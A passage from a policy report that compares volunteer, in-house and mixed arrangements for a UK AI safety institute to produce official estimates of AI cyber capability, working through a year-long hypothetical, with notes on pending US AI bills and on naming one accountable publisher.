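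All of these plans assume that the tests are good enough to support a decision to approve or refuse a model. Jackson and colleagues point out that current tests are often run under controlled, simplified conditions, so it is difficult to infer real-world risk from the scores. This is a more serious problem for approvals than for a statistical series, because a statistician can publish a wide range and improve it next quarter, while an official has to decide yes or no.

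None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills split from the draft had reached the House floor by mid-September, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what kind of AI legislation they would pursue.

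### A cyber time horizon through one year

The differences between volunteer, in-house and mixed production are easier to see with a single indicator. Suppose the British government wants an estimate of the cyber time horizon at the end of January, April, July and October 2027. The January estimate goes smoothly. In March a new model solves every task in the test. In June a developer refuses to share an unreleased model. The October estimate is wrong because experts' guesses of how long the new tasks take people were 50% too high.

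| | Volunteers | In-house | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Five university teams, sharing one set of tasks and using models already on sale | AISI | AISI, and a nonprofit that has its own tasks |
| Who hands work to whom | The teams send results to an academic chair, who sends a combined figure to the department | Developers give AISI access; testers send scores to analysts; analysts send the estimate to the chief statistician | As in-house, but AISI also sends scores to a university group, and both outside groups send results back |
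| March: the test is too easy | New tasks are ready for July at the earliest | New tasks may be ready for April | The nonprofit's tasks may still be hard enough |
| June: a model is missing | No effect | The estimate may leave out the best model | The same, unless the nonprofit has access |
| October: a mistake in the new tasks | One of the teams may notice | Nobody outside can see it | The nonprofit's trend looks different |
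| Most likely failure | Nobody builds the next test | A mistake goes unnoticed | Something arrives late, or a disagreement drags on |

Volunteers can do the calculations well, but they would struggle to measure how long new tasks take human experts. Suppose 30 replacement tasks are already written and take an average of 24 hours each. If two security experts do every task, that is 1,440 hours of work. Twelve volunteers who each give one day a week would need 15 weeks. By then AI models' time horizon would have grown by about two-thirds, assuming it doubles every 4.7 months, and some of the new tasks might already be too easy. Ten paid experts working full time would finish in under four weeks. Volunteers would also be hard to recruit, because very few security professionals will spend three unpaid working days on a single task.

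Money gets AISI through March, but it is vulnerable in October because it has only its own estimate. Suppose the true horizon doubled from 8 hours in January to 16 in October, a doubling time of nine months. If the new tasks raised the October estimate to 24 hours, the estimated doubling time would be 5.7 months, and ministers would believe that AI was advancing much faster than it was. Because the tasks are secret, an outsider could only recalculate the horizon from AISI's scores, and would get the same wrong answer.

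Under the mixed arrangement, the nonprofit gets a figure close to nine months from its tasks. The two teams then run one model on each other's tasks, find that the gap comes from AISI's new tasks, and pay experts to redo ten of them. They would find the mistake, though it might take several weeks.

Sharing the work with outside groups adds handoffs. In this example, each in-house estimate depends on three things arriving on time. Each mixed estimate depends on seven, because the nonprofit also has to get access to the models, the university needs AISI's scores, and both groups have to report back. If each arrives on time 98% of the time, AISI has a 78% chance of publishing all four estimates on schedule if it works alone, and a 57% chance if it works with both groups.

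AISI could publish its own figure on the fixed date and add the outside results when they arrive, which takes the chance back up to 78%. The forecast hubs work in much the same way, since the organisers combine whatever has arrived by the deadline. AISI would also need to write a rule for disagreements before anybody sees the numbers. For example, it could promise that whenever the two doubling times differ by more than a quarter, it will print them side by side and publish an explanation within two months.

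### Whether naming one publisher is enough

A mixed arrangement makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for errors. If the October figure is wrong, AISI can blame the experts' guesses, the university group can say it only checked the arithmetic, and the minister can say that three respected organisations were involved. A purely in-house estimate may be wrong more often, but Parliament knows whom to question about it.

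The usual answer is to make one named publisher responsible for the whole estimate, as UKHSA was for R. The FRONTIER Act applies the same principle to its verifiers, who could subcontract specialised work but would remain fully responsible for it.

Naming one publisher makes it clear who should correct an error, but it doesn't ensure that the publisher checks for errors, as a British mistake in October 2020 shows. Commercial laboratories were sending their Covid-19 results to Public Health England as text files, and an automatic process loaded them into an old spreadsheet format with a limited number of rows, dropping any rows over the limit. Over about a week, 15,841 cases were left out of the daily figures, and contact tracers didn't receive them either. Because Public Health England was clearly the publisher, nobody had to argue about who should fix the error, and the agency added the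 missing cases within days of finding the fault. But it hadn't been checking that the number of results going in matched the number coming out.

Naming a publisher therefore settles who has to explain and correct a figure. It does less to prevent mistakes, unless the publisher has the skill and the right to inspect what its partners send. If it only puts its name on their work, it may be unable to find an error. That is a good reason for AISI to keep enough staff to run the whole calculation alone, even in years when outsiders do half of it. It should also own the tasks and data it pays for, as Whittlestone and Clark advised, so it can replace a partner that stops delivering.

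The publisher also can't be held responsible for things it has no power over. The CDC published the Covid-19 forecasts, but it could not make hospitals keep reporting once the federal requirement had lapsed. AISI would be in the same position if a developer withheld a model in June. It could disclose this beside the estimate, but the developer would be responsible for the gap, as would Parliament if it had not given AISI a right of access to the model.

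A single publisher also has an incentive to leave out a partner's result that makes its own look bad. Sarma and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to be able to check influential AI forecasts, partly so that no one institution controls the checking. The outside groups' contracts with AISI should therefore let them publish their own estimates on the same day as the official one, even if AISI disagrees with those estimates.
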